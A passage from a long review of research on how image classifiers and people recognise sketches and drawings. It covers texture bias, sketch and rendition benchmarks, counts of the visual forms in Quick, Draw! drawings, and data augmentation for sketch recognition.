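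The most direct evidence on drawings comes from people, and it measures their speed, not a program's accuracy. According to Ollikka and colleagues, Jolicoeur found in 1985 that the time people need to name a sketch of an everyday object grows in proportion to how far it is tilted from upright. For classifiers, the TU-Berlin drawings of an elephant and a keyboard that Wang and colleagues' network misnamed are isolated examples.

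A fair test would need the same people to draw each object from the side, the front and above, so that skill and style stay constant. It would also need people to name the drawings, because an elephant drawn from directly above may be unrecognisable to anyone.

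## Since 2018: Unusual styles, missing detail and added clutter

A pencil drawing of a cat's face can show all the usual parts from the usual angle, but a classifier trained on photographs may still get it wrong because the drawing has no fur. Many researchers had assumed that networks recognise objects mainly by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects. If so, the missing fur would matter little. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by showing the same pictures to people and networks.

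### Outlines filled with the wrong texture

The researchers collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds from 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car, bottle and truck. They showed these in colour, in greyscale, as black silhouettes and as edge drawings that a program had traced. People saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures. People and networks named almost all the colour and greyscale pictures correctly. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and worse still on the edge drawings.

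The errors could also have arisen because silhouettes and edge drawings look very different overall from the photographs on which the networks had trained, so this result alone doesn't show that networks rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used a program to make 1,280 pictures that look more like photographs but combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used only source pictures that all four networks had named correctly. They told participants that there was no right answer and asked them to click on what they saw.

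| | Answers that followed the outline | Answers that followed the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16, another network of the period | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages leave out answers that matched neither clue, which were common because many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. "Texture" here means any pattern that looks much the same across the whole picture, so a photograph full of bottles counts as a bottle texture.

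The bias towards texture seems to come from the training photographs. One modified version of ResNet-50 processes only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot learn how they fit together, yet the correct class was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet's test photographs. When a network can do this well from patches, training does little to make it learn whole shapes.

To remove this shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface texture no longer indicated the class. When trained and tested on the repainted pictures, the patch network had the right class among its five guesses only 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. This ResNet-50 also followed the outline in 81% of its answers to the contradictory pictures, compared with 22% after normal training. The same network design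 can therefore learn to use shape if the training pictures require it. But the ResNet-50 trained only on repainted pictures named 60.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, down from 76.1% after normal training.

Texture, like the profile view of the shoe in the first section, is a clue that nearly always appears with the class in training. A line drawing removes this clue and can also mislead the network, because a patch containing only a curve or a few strokes may resemble part of a different object.

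### Tests made of sketches, cartoons and sculptures

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, found errors of this kind on ImageNet-Sketch, a test they built from 50,000 black-and-white pictures, 50 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, collected 100 results for each and deleted the unsuitable ones by hand. If fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. People chose to publish these sketches, so the sketches are probably more polished on average than the drawings in Quick, Draw!, which players have only 20 seconds to make.

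AlexNet, trained on ImageNet photographs, named 12.0% of the sketches correctly. Guessing would give 0.1%, so some of what it learned from photographs carried over. When Yu and colleagues trained the same network design on TU-Berlin drawings, it named 68.6% of new drawings correctly. That test had a quarter as many classes, but the difference suggests that AlexNet can learn line drawings if it trains on them.

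Its errors included labelling a stethoscope as a hook, a tricycle as a safety pin and an Afghan hound as a mop. Wang and colleagues think the network responded to one part of each picture, such as the curve of the stethoscope or the frame that supports the tricycle's seat. To discourage this, they added small side classifiers, each of which predicts the class from a single spot in an early layer, and trained the network to make these predictions fail while keeping its final answer right. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 13.1%. The altered network correctly classified 1,617 sketches that AlexNet had got wrong, but misclassified 1,098 that AlexNet had got right, including keyboards with missing keys, which it labelled as crossword puzzles.

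Training on repainted photographs helped more. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reports that AlexNet scored 17.6% on ImageNet-Sketch after such training, compared with 10.3% and 12.0% for two ordinarily trained versions. It still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong, so either reliance on texture explains only part of AlexNet's trouble with sketches, or repainting removes only part of that reliance.

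Some sketches may also contain too little information to identify one class among 1,000. ImageNet has separate classes for the Norwich terrier and the Norfolk terrier, which are hard to tell apart even in a good drawing. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, avoided such pairs by using only 200 of the classes in their test, ImageNet-R. The R stands for renditions, meaning depictions other than photographs, such as sketches, cartoons, paintings and sculptures. The researchers found most of the 30,000 pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr with searches such as "lighthouse cartoon", and included line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. Paid workers chose the pictures that matched their class, and graduate students checked their choices.

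ImageNet's makers told their workers to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings". A few classes, such as triceratops, contain many renditions anyway, but most contain almost none, so giving rare pictures more weight can't make up for the shortage.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that ResNet-50 was 56 percentage points less accurate on renditions of 200 classes than on photographs of the same classes. They then tried several changes to the network and its training.

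| Network and training | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about ten times as many labelled pictures | 93.0% | 37.2% |
| ResNet-50, with repainted photographs added | 91.1% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-50, with two kinds of strong distortion added | 92.0% | 46.8% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 93.2% | 41.3% |

Additional labelled pictures from a larger version of ImageNet raised accuracy on renditions by only 1.1 points, while distorting the existing photographs raised it by 10.7. One method mixes several simple edits of a picture, and the other passes the picture through a second network while disturbing its internal calculations. Both change surface patterns but usually leave the object recognisable, which fits the idea that reliance on texture is part of the problem.

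Another kind of extra data had a much larger effect. A bigger network trained first on about a billion Instagram pictures, with hashtags as labels, correctly named 75.8% of the renditions, compared with 42.5% without that training. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that Instagram contains many artworks and cartoons. Without examining the pictures, they could not tell whether renditions were still unfamiliar to the network. The network may therefore have improved because it had already seen renditions, rather than because enough photographs can teach a network to recognise drawings.

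Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network to classify shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico and tested it on French ones. Its error rate rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and no distortion helped much here either. French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, so recognising them requires learning new visual forms, which scrambling the surfaces of North American shopfronts doesn't supply.

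People cope with changes of style far better than classifiers do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment by Biederman and Ju, which found that people recognise line drawings as quickly and accurately as photographs. Most renditions of common objects therefore probably contain enough information to identify the object, and a classifier that fails on them has not learned to use it.

Recent models do much better on both tests. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) lists accuracies of 87.7% on ImageNet-R and 59.6% on ImageNet-Sketch for a model trained to match pictures with text. *DINOv3* reports gains over its predecessor of 10 points on ImageNet-R and 6 on ImageNet-Sketch, making a network trained only on pictures comparable with the best image-text models. In February 2026, *Xray-Visual Models* reported the best results so far on both tests.

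The 28-point gap between the two scores in the 2025 paper has several possible causes. ImageNet-Sketch has five times as many classes, some of them hard to tell apart, and its pictures have no colour. A network could therefore recognise drawings fairly well and still score much lower on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet-R.

### Photographs with labels and sketches without

Collecting unlabelled drawings is easier than labelling them, so researchers have tested whether unlabelled drawings are enough. In *SketchTransfer*, Lamb, Ozair and colleagues (2019) trained networks on labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and on 90,000 unlabelled Quick, Draw! sketches. The networks then had to name 22,500 other sketches from nine of the classes, because Quick, Draw! has no deer class.

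| Training | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 11% |
| Labelled photographs only | 23.3% to 38.7%, depending on the method |
| Labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches, best method | 58.9% |
| Labelled sketches | 87.3% |

The best method combined several techniques. One adds a second network that is trained to predict, from the first network's internal representation of a picture, whether it is a photograph or a sketch. The first network is trained to make the second fail, so it learns similar representations for both. Other techniques train the network to give the same answer when a sketch changes slightly, which penalises it for placing the boundary between two classes within a dense cluster of similar sketches. Researchers before Lamb and colleagues had used the same combination to transfer between two collections of handwritten and photographed digits, where it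 almost matched training with labels.

The network trained only on photographs did best on planes, trucks and ships. Unlabelled sketches helped most with birds, cats, dogs, frogs and horses, but the network still confused cats with dogs and dogs with horses. Many players draw just the animal's face, and Lamb and colleagues point out that the ears, pointed for a cat and round for a dog, are then often the only clear difference. Photographs also show fur, colour and bodies, so a network trained on them may never need to learn that the ears matter.

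Some of the task's nine labels also covered several kinds of animal. Lions and tigers counted as cats, and "bird" included owls, penguins and flamingos. These animals look different from one another, and a network has to connect each with the right class without a label. The 28-point gap between the last two rows therefore reflects more than the difference between photographs and drawings of the same thing. Each score is also an average of only two training runs, and the best method's results varied by almost three points around that average.

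These low scores seem to conflict with a 2018 study by Fan, Yamins and Turk-Browne, which reported that the higher layers of a network trained only on photographs also capture the features that matter for recognising drawings. Both results can be true if a network's internal description of a drawing contains useful information that its final layer doesn't use. Training on photographs sets that layer's weights for pictures with colour and texture, so they may suit drawings badly. Researchers can check this by keeping the rest of the network fixed and training a new final layer on labelled drawings. The networks in SketchTransfer also learned from far smaller and less detailed photographs than those in ImageNet, so they may have learned fewer features that apply to drawings.

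### Drawings made in four seconds

In *Evaluating machine comprehension of sketch meaning at different levels of abstraction* (2023), Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues replaced the final layer in this way to study the effect of missing detail. They collected more than 90,000 sketches of 128 kinds of thing, such as lions, banjos and cars, from 5,563 people who had 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds per drawing. People saw a photograph as a reminder of what the thing looked like, but the instructions were to draw the general idea and not that particular example. The researchers assigned the time limits at random, so differences between the groups should come from the time and not from the drawers' skill. Shorter limits produced drawings with fewer strokes.

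Another 1,709 people labelled a sample of 8,192 sketches, giving up to five guesses per sketch from a list of 1,854 names. *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023), a longer report on the same drawings, gives the results.

| Time to draw | Labels that were exactly right | Relatedness of the labels to the right one (chance is about 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 0.63 |
| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 0.70 |
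| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 0.75 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 0.79 |

These scores are far below the 73% that people achieved on TU-Berlin, but the scoring was much stricter. People chose from more than seven times as many names, and the score counts every label they gave, so a second guess after a correct first one lowers it. The last column shows that people often understood roughly what a drawing meant even when they did not pick the exact word.

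The researchers tested 12 networks, most of them trained on ImageNet photographs. They gave each network a new final layer, trained that layer on labelled sketches and tested the network on sketches it had not seen. The networks' accuracy rose by an average of about 0.9 percentage points for each extra second the drawer had, or roughly 26 points between 4 and 32 seconds. People's accuracy rose by about 0.6 points per second. Both people and networks therefore depend on detail, but the slopes don't establish which are better at recognising sketches, because the networks chose among only 128 classes and had trained on drawings from the same study. A similar advantage helped Sketch-a-Net outscore people on TU-Berlin.

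Comparing patterns of errors avoids some of this problem. Mukherjee and colleagues checked whether the networks did badly on the same kinds of sketches as people, such as lions drawn in four seconds. The more accurate networks generally matched people's successes and failures better. CLIP, the only one of the 12 trained on pictures with captions, matched them best, and MLP-Mixer, trained on ImageNet, matched them poorly. The networks also largely agreed with one another about which classes were uncertain. *SEVA* expanded the comparison to 17 networks and found that even the best was far less consistent with people than people were with each other.

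Recognition depends on what kind of detail is missing, as well as how much. In *Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception*, Tang and Ley (2023) trained networks to name regular polygons, from triangles to octagons. All the networks correctly named more than 99.7% of whole polygons they had not seen before. The researchers then erased part of each outline, either around the corners or in the middle of the sides, and tested the networks again without further training.

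With 30% of the outline erased, ResNet-18 still recognised an average of 91% of the shapes when the corners were missing, but only 60% when the gaps were in the sides. It recognised almost none of the hexagons and heptagons with gaps in their sides, even though all their corners were intact. With half the outline erased, the averages fell to 43% for missing corners and 39% for gaps in the sides. Two of the other three networks also did worse with gaps in the sides, and the remaining one did about equally badly either way.

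In a 1987 experiment by Biederman, people briefly saw sketches of everyday objects, and erased corners hurt their recognition much more than gaps along the lines, the reverse of the networks' pattern. The comparison is loose, because Biederman used different pictures. People had also seen partly hidden and broken outlines all their lives, while the networks had trained only on complete polygons. More varied training might reduce the difference. But a gap that a drawer expects the viewer to fill in may hurt a network's recognition much more than a person's.

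### Backgrounds and stray lines

Extra content can hurt recognition even when the whole object is visible. Wang and colleagues give the example of sea turtles, which people usually photograph in the sea, and tortoises, which they usually photograph on land. A classifier can learn to tell them apart by the water, and may then misclassify a sea turtle on a beach.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers' reliance on backgrounds by separating objects in photographs from their backgrounds and recombining them. The classifiers could do better than chance from the background alone, and they often misnamed a fully visible object on a misleading background. More accurate classifiers depended less on the background. Borji's results with cropped ObjectNet photographs also suggest that surroundings affect recognition, although cropping enlarges the object as well.

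Researchers have tested clutter in drawings much less than drawing style or unusual angles in photographs, partly because drawing tests often exclude it. Mukherjee and colleagues told people not to add text, arrows or background, such as grass under a horse. The students who checked ImageNet-R removed pictures that contained more than one of the labelled classes. These rules make the results easier to interpret, but a high score on such a test does not show how a classifier would handle a horse standing on grass beside the artist's name.

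There are good reasons to expect that clutter would do more harm in a drawing than in a photograph. A drawing may have only five or six strokes, so one extra line is a large share of everything the classifier has to go on. The cats and dogs in SketchTransfer make a useful example. Suppose that 60% of dog drawings and 10% of cat drawings have round ears, and that the two animals are equally common. On this clue alone, a face with round ears is six times as likely to be a dog as a cat. Now a stray line lands beside the nose and looks like a whisker. If 50% of cat drawings and 5% of dog drawings have a line there, the line favours "cat" by ten to one. Assuming that ears and whiskers vary independently within each class, the combined odds are:

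dog : cat = (0.60 × 0.05) : (0.10 × 0.50) = 0.03 : 0.05

One line raises the probability of "cat" from 14% to 62.5%, which changes the answer. In a photograph, the fur, the muzzle and the body might also each favour "dog" by five to one, and the same line would leave the odds at 75 to 1 in favour of "dog". These numbers are invented, but they show why a mark that barely matters in a detailed picture can decide the class of a sparse one.

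A person may notice that the line doesn't belong to the face and ignore it, but a classifier trained on clean drawings has few chances to learn this. In *Sketching without Worrying*, Bhunia and colleagues (2022) studied extra strokes in a related task, searching for the photograph that matches a person's sketch. They trained an added component to find and discard strokes that hurt the search, and the results improved. This shows that extra strokes harm sketch-based search, but the study didn't measure how often they change how a classifier labels a drawing.

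Quick, Draw! contains drawings with extra marks, but keeping only the drawings flagged as recognized probably discards many examples that could teach a classifier to ignore stray lines.

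## Since 2021: Counting the ways people draw the same thing

Google's overlays showed that countries draw chairs differently, but not how many ways people draw a chair or how common each way is. Later studies tried to measure both. In Quick, Draw!, the shoe reportedly narrowed to one sneaker-like form, and the later results also help to judge how typical that is of other classes.

### A score for how alike two drawings are

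Lewis, Balamurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Variability in Shared Meaning through Millions of Sketches*, showed 267 people pairs of Quick, Draw! drawings of a tree, bread, a chair, a house or a bird. About 13 people rated each of the 1,000 pairs on a seven-point scale from almost identical to completely different. Nobody could rate millions of pairs this way, so the researchers looked for a formula that would predict the ratings.

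The researchers first tried the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between any point in one drawing and the nearest point in the other. A single stray line can make it large. This measure explained 16% of the variance in the ratings. The researchers then combined five measures: the average gap instead of the largest, two other distances between the drawings' points, and the differences in the number and length of the strokes. The combination explained 28% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.53, so it is useful for averages over many pairs but unreliable for any single pair.

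Lewis and colleagues applied the formula to 288 words in the 20 countries with the most drawings. For each word in each country, they took a random sample of 1,000 drawings, formed 500 pairs and predicted how dissimilar people would judge the two drawings in each pair to be. They measured variability as the standard deviation of the 500 predictions divided by their average.

Countries with larger and denser populations had less variable drawings. The researchers had expected this, because people who interact more should settle on shared conventions. In earlier laboratory work, people who repeatedly drew the same things for each other ended up with simpler and more consistent drawings, so that a rabbit might be drawn as just two ears. But the most variable country scored only about 6% higher than the least variable one.

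Emotional arousal, or how strongly a word stirs emotion, had a clearer effect. Drawings of exciting things such as tornadoes varied less than drawings of dull ones, and so did drawings of pleasant things such as angels. But arousal alone explains only about 5% of the variation between words.

The measure of variability can also make a class with no drawing convention appear less variable than a class with a strong one. If everyone draws a class the same way, and the pairs average 2 on the seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.25. If each person draws another class differently, and the pairs average 6 with the same standard deviation, the score is only 0.08.

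Something like this probably happened with shapes. Drawings of less concrete words varied more, but the effect came mainly from shape words such as "circle" and "square", so these must have scored as highly variable. Yet the web project *Forma Fluens*, which overlaid drawings from the same game, lists the circle among the classes that people draw most alike. The findings on population and arousal may have the same problem, and comparing the average ratings directly would show whether they do.

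### From 223 million drawings to a count of forms

A single score can't show whether people draw something in one form that varies a lot or in two forms that each vary little. Pera and colleagues therefore sorted the drawings of each class into groups. They had 2.6 billion sketches across 344 classes, which players in 236 countries and territories made between November 2016 and December 2019.

They first kept the 100 countries with the most drawings and took at most 10,000 drawings per class from each, to limit how much any one country could contribute. This left about 223 million drawings. A program then rebuilt each drawing as a centred image, which DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, converted into 384 numbers.

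Groups are hard to find among points with 384 coordinates, so the researchers reduced each drawing's coordinates to 40 numbers that preserved as much of the variation as possible. They then used a method called UMAP to place every drawing on a flat map, with similar drawings close together.

The researchers then used a method called DBSCAN to find crowded areas in each class's map. It draws a circle of fixed radius around each point, treats the point as part of a crowd if the circle contains enough others, and joins neighbouring crowds into one cluster. Points outside any crowd count as noise. The researchers chose the radius that gave the densest and best-separated clusters. They also counted any cluster with less than 1% of the drawings as noise, to avoid having many tiny forms.

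The median class had two visual forms. The donut had one, the watermelon had nine, and the crow was an outlier with 21. People drew fish facing left or right, and pizzas as slices or whole pies. Their phones included landlines and several kinds of smartphone.

These counts are less certain for many classes, because DBSCAN labelled more than three-quarters of the drawings as noise in at least half of the classes. For the classes with the most noise, the researchers used a cruder method in which they laid a grid over the map, kept the fuller squares and joined those that touched.

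A large share of noise doesn't necessarily mean that people drew a class in many different ways. DBSCAN classed 98% of wine bottles and 99% of dragons as noise, but *Forma Fluens* lists the wine bottle among the classes that people draw most alike and the dragon among the most varied. DBSCAN may have broken one continuous cloud of nearly identical bottles into clusters too small to count. The counts are therefore most reliable for classes such as the clarinet, where only 14% of the drawings were noise.

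Pera and colleagues repeated the analysis for nine classes with features from CLIP. The ranking of classes by share of noise was similar to the one from DINOv2, with a correlation of 0.83. The study didn't test whether DINOv2's features match people's judgements. In the earlier *What 50 Million Drawings Can Tell Us About Shared Meaning*, Lewis and Lupyan compared people's ratings with features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs. The correlation was only 0.20, lower than the 0.29 for the Hausdorff distance. DINOv2 is much newer and may match people's judgements better.

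### A pizza slice next to a triangle

Two forms of one class can look very different. Pera and colleagues took the average features of each form and ranked all the other classes by similarity to it. The pizza slice was closest to the triangle, followed by ice cream, diamond, stop sign and star. The whole pizza ranked 284th among the 344 classes.

Pizza is an extreme case of a general pattern. A form's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class only 6.3% of the time. On average, the first form from the same class appeared about 9% of the way down the list of neighbours.

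A classifier for "pizza" therefore has to give the same label to two groups of pictures that have little in common. Training on whole pizzas probably helps it little in recognising slices, and a slice without toppings fits the class "triangle" equally well. The ranking comes from DINOv2's features, so a person might judge the two forms to be more alike.

### Does a class collapse to one form?

Pera and colleagues found a single dominant form in only a few classes, which suggests that the uniformity Jana and Lovejoy found among shoes is unusual.

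The two findings are compatible, however, because the number of forms in a class doesn't show how common each one is. A class with 95% sneakers and 5% high heels has two forms, and so does a class that is half slices and half pies. As in the invented shoe example, a classifier can do very badly on high heels and still score well overall. To predict such failures, researchers need to know each form's share of the training data as well as the number of forms.

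The count of two also depends on how the researchers collected and sorted the drawings. Some of their choices probably made the number too low, and others too high.

The dataset contains only drawings that the game's network recognised, which probably lowers the count. As an invented example, suppose that 1.5% of players draw a rare form, and the network recognises half of those drawings but 90% of the common ones. The rare form's share of the recognised drawings falls to 0.84%, below the 1% limit, so it can no longer be told apart from noise. The British power outlets show that recognition can differ between groups of drawings.

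The 1% limit also lowers the count of ways people draw the same thing. After the researchers capped each country's contribution, the average class had about 649,000 drawings, so a form that 6,000 people had drawn would still count as noise. Those 6,000 drawings would be 75 times as many as TU-Berlin has for a whole class.

Players in the United States made 41.3% of the 2.6 billion sketches, an average of about 3.1 million per class. Without a correction, American habits would have hidden many forms drawn elsewhere. The cap of 10,000 largely removes this problem by reducing the American share of an average class to about 1.5%.

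But the cap makes the count a poor description of the original data. Thailand supplied 0.78% of the sketches, so a form drawn by every Thai player and nobody else would fall below the 1% limit in the full collection but could pass it after the cap. The count therefore overstates how many forms would each make up at least 1% of the examples for a classifier trained on all the drawings.

The cap also can't correct for the absence of people who never played. The researchers note that playing required a device, an internet connection and free time. People in similar circumstances may draw more alike than the population as a whole, which would lower the count.

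Drawings cut short by a correct guess could lower or raise the count. Two forms that differ only in their last details might merge into one, or unfinished drawings, such as power outlets without sockets, might form a group of their own. In *SEA*, a comparison of three collections, a recognition model was less confident of the right label for Quick, Draw! sketches than for those in TU-Berlin, and the researchers attribute this to incomplete drawings.

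Mirror images count as separate forms, so a fish facing left and a fish facing right count as two. This is the most serious obstacle to concluding that classes don't collapse, because one side view drawn in both directions would also produce a median of two. Pizzas, phones and watermelons clearly have forms that differ in more than direction, but Pera and colleagues don't report how many of the other classes split only by direction. They could find out by mirroring the drawings so that all of them face the same way before grouping them.

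Left-right differences also affect a classifier less than other differences do, because its makers can mirror the training pictures to cover both directions.

### Different mixtures in different countries

Pera and colleagues also measured how the mixture of forms differs between countries. For each country and form, they calculated an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (country's drawings in this form ÷ its drawings in other forms) ÷ (the same ratio for all other countries)

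Suppose 600 of 1,000 Australian drawings of watermelons show slices, compared with 400 of every 1,000 elsewhere. The odds ratio is (600 ÷ 400) ÷ (400 ÷ 600), or 2.25, so slices are over-represented in the Australian drawings. These figures are invented, but in the overlays of *Forma Fluens* the typical Australian watermelon is a slice, while the typical German and Ukrainian ones are whole. The same project found that people in Japan and Taiwan mostly draw traffic lights horizontally, and that people in India, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and Thailand draw fish facing left, while fish drawn elsewhere face no consistent direction.

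Countries with similar odds ratios formed recognisable groups, such as South America, the English-speaking countries and the former Soviet Union. Lewis and colleagues had found a similar pattern by comparing average ratings, a method that avoids the flaw in their measure of variability. Drawings were more alike between countries that were close together, had similar languages or exchanged more migrants.

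Pera and colleagues then compared their groups of countries with the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The sketches matched the survey 32% better than a comparison of the countries' words did. That advantage fell to between 3% and 4% when they used only the 25 or 50 countries with the most drawings, so it depends heavily on which countries are included. The evidence that drawings differ by region is stronger than the evidence that they match the survey better than words do.

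### Splitting classes for tests with few examples

Mixed classes cause a problem for one-shot drawing tests, in which a program is given one picture of something new and has to produce others of the same kind. If the picture shows a digital clock, the program cannot infer from it that round clocks with hands also belong to the class.

Boutin, Fel and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Diffusion Models as Artists* by splitting the 345 Quick, Draw! classes into 665 classes that each contain one visual form. They call the result QuickDraw-FS, for "few-shot". They first trained a network on 15,000 drawings per class to produce features in which similar drawings lie close together. They then used a program to divide another 5,000 drawings of each class into six clusters.

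This method always finds six clusters, whether or not six forms exist, so the researchers dropped clusters with fewer than 500 drawings, clusters whose members were too unlike one another, and clusters too close to another to be a separate form. They also removed two clusters of junk that they spotted by eye. About a third of the 2,070 original clusters remained. From each, the researchers kept 500 drawings and chose the one nearest the centre as the example to show to programs.

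| | Pera and colleagues | Boutin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings sorted per class | About 649,000 on average | 5,000 |
| Smallest group that counts as a form | 1% of the class | 10% of the class |
| Most forms a class can have | No fixed limit | 6 |
| Forms per class | Median of 2 | Average of 1.9 |

The two studies' similar results support each other less than they seem to. Boutin and colleagues ignored forms with a share between 1% and 10%, which the other study could count, and they chose their cut-offs to build a usable test, not to estimate how many forms exist. But even with a limit ten times as strict, the average class has nearly two forms.

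Drawings within a regrouped class still vary, but they all show one form of the object. On a scale of how much the drawings in a class differ, the regrouped classes average 0.48, compared with 0.37 for Omniglot, an older collection for which people copied handwritten characters. Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Representation Matters*, used the regrouped drawings to compare people with image-generating programs and concluded that the gap in one-shot drawing had almost closed. Their test measures whether a program can vary a corded phone in the way people do. It does not measure whether the program can learn that a corded phone and a smartphone share a name, because the regrouping deliberately limits each class to one form.

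### Drawings made without the game

All these counts come from a game with a time limit and a network that determines when a drawing is finished. For *Drawings of THINGS*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2026) asked 1,314 people to draw objects so that a stranger could name them, with no time limit and no such network. The collection has 28,627 drawings of 1,854 objects, over five times as many classes as Quick, Draw!. Annotators removed about 4% of the original drawings because they were illegible scribbles, written words or offensive images, but they did not remove drawings for being unusual.

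Another 1,557 people named the drawings from a list of all 1,854 objects. Their first answer was exactly right 21.8% of the time on average. An earlier study by the same team used the same list, and 19.9% of the labels for drawings made in 32 seconds were right. The two studies used different objects and scored answers differently, but the small gap suggests that extra time alone doesn't make most drawings easy to name.

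People named 52.7% of photographs correctly, compared with 26.5% of drawings, when any of a person's guesses could count. Chocolate, tigers and frogs were much harder to recognise in drawings, but 211 of the objects, including reindeer, palm trees and popsicles, were easier. A simple drawing can therefore be a better guide to a class than a photograph, perhaps because the person drawing it includes the parts that identify the object and leaves out the rest.

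The researchers also found that wrong guesses were closer in meaning to the right answer for more typical objects, with a correlation of 0.35. Typicality here means how well an object represents a broader category, as a dog represents animals, not whether someone drew the dog in the usual way. The result is therefore not evidence that conventional drawings are easier to recognise.

The collection has only about 15 drawings per object, too few to count forms reliably. A form that one person in ten draws would be missing from a set of 15 about a fifth of the time, and a form that one in a hundred draws would be missing 86% of the time. Researchers could still combine the classes that also appear in Quick, Draw! and compare how often the most common form occurs in each collection. If that form is more common in Quick, Draw!, that would suggest the game's time limit and guessing network narrow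 what people draw.

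## Since 2019: Changing the training data to widen recognition

Counting the visual forms in a training set doesn't prove that a missing form causes a classifier's errors. To test that, researchers have to change the data and retrain the classifier. Any errors that remain may come from ambiguous pictures or from the classifier's design.

### Altered copies of the same sketches

The easiest change is to alter drawings that a collection already contains. Yu and colleagues had mirrored, shifted and slightly turned the sketches used to train Sketch-a-Net. For a later version, Sketch-a-Net 2.0, they also dropped some strokes and bent others. Altering strokes in this way requires a record of the order in which the person drew them, so it doesn't work on a photograph of a sketch. *Sketch-Specific Data Augmentation for Freehand Sketch Recognition* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method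 that needs only the finished picture.

Their program reduces every line to its centre and cuts the 256-pixel-wide picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels. In each square it fits a smooth curve to the main line. Four points define this curve, two at its ends and two that pull its middle to one side or the other. The program then moves the points at random, by up to eight pixels in each direction, and warps the drawing to match. The new sketch looks as if someone had drawn the same thing again with slightly different curves.

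Zheng and colleagues made ten altered copies of each training sketch in the TU-Berlin collection and used them to train two networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose from 79.7% to 82.1% for ResNet-152 and from 79.6% to 81.8% for DenseNet-161.

| Alteration of the training sketches | Accuracy of ResNet-152 |
|---|---|
| None | 79.25% |
| Random mix of shifting, turning, stretching and slanting | 80.46% |
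| Turning and mirroring | 80.55% |
| Turning only | 80.66% |
| Dropping and bending strokes, as in Sketch-a-Net 2.0 | 80.88% |
| Moving the points of fitted curves | 82.05% |

Their highest score, 84.27%, also depended on combining two networks and on rebuilding every drawing, including the test drawings, from 150 average strokes to make the sketches more alike. Rebuilding alone left the accuracy of ResNet-152 almost unchanged, at 79.65%.

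The gains suggest that the networks had seen too few of the small variations in line between different people's drawings of the same view. Because this was a matched test, the gains are not evidence about unusual views. An altered copy, like a mirrored one, only moves lines already in the drawing, so it can't show a new side of the object.

Copying every sketch equally doesn't change the proportion of each view in the training data. Adding ten copies of each turns about 45 side views of buses in a training split into about 495, and eight angled views into 88. Angled views still make up 15% of the class, and front views are still absent. Researchers could copy only the angled buses to give them more weight, but all the copies would be variations on the same eight drawings. The artificial power outlets that Sattigeri and colleagues generated had a similar limit, because they blended British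 and Canadian shapes that the data already contained.

### Drawings collected in use

Collecting new drawings avoids this limit, but the collection method can introduce another mismatch. In *On Training Sketch Recognizers for New Domains*, Yesilbek and Sezgin (2021) adapted an open-source strategy game so that players could command it by drawing symbols, such as a turret or a light tank. The researchers then collected drawings of the symbols in three ways.

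In the first, people sat in a quiet room and copied symbols from a screen onto a tablet. In the second, people did the same under time pressure. They earned more points for faster drawings and were told to beat earlier participants. In the third, ten people played the actual game against a computer opponent. No program could yet recognise the symbols, so a hidden person identified each drawing and sent the answer back to the game. The players learned this only afterwards.

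The researchers trained nine classifiers on each set of drawings and tested them on all three. The table gives the results for a support vector machine with hand-designed features and for a small network derived from Sketch-a-Net.

| Tested on | Trained on | Support vector machine | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live play | Live play | 98.7% | 91.5% |
| Live play | Hurried copying | 94.0% | 83.3% |
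| Live play | Unhurried copying | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| Hurried copying | Hurried copying | 96.1% | 87.9% |
| Hurried copying | Live play | 89.4% | 87.1% |
| Hurried copying | Unhurried copying | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Unhurried copying | Unhurried copying | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Unhurried copying | Live play | 95.0% | 90.5% |
| Unhurried copying | Hurried copying | 97.1% | 92.5% |

Training on copied symbols lowered the support vector machine's accuracy on drawings from live play by 4.1 to 4.7 points and the network's by 5.8 to 8.2. The support vector machine made at least four times as many errors as a result. Training on live play and testing on copies usually lowered accuracy less, although the support vector machine lost 6.7 points on hurried copies.

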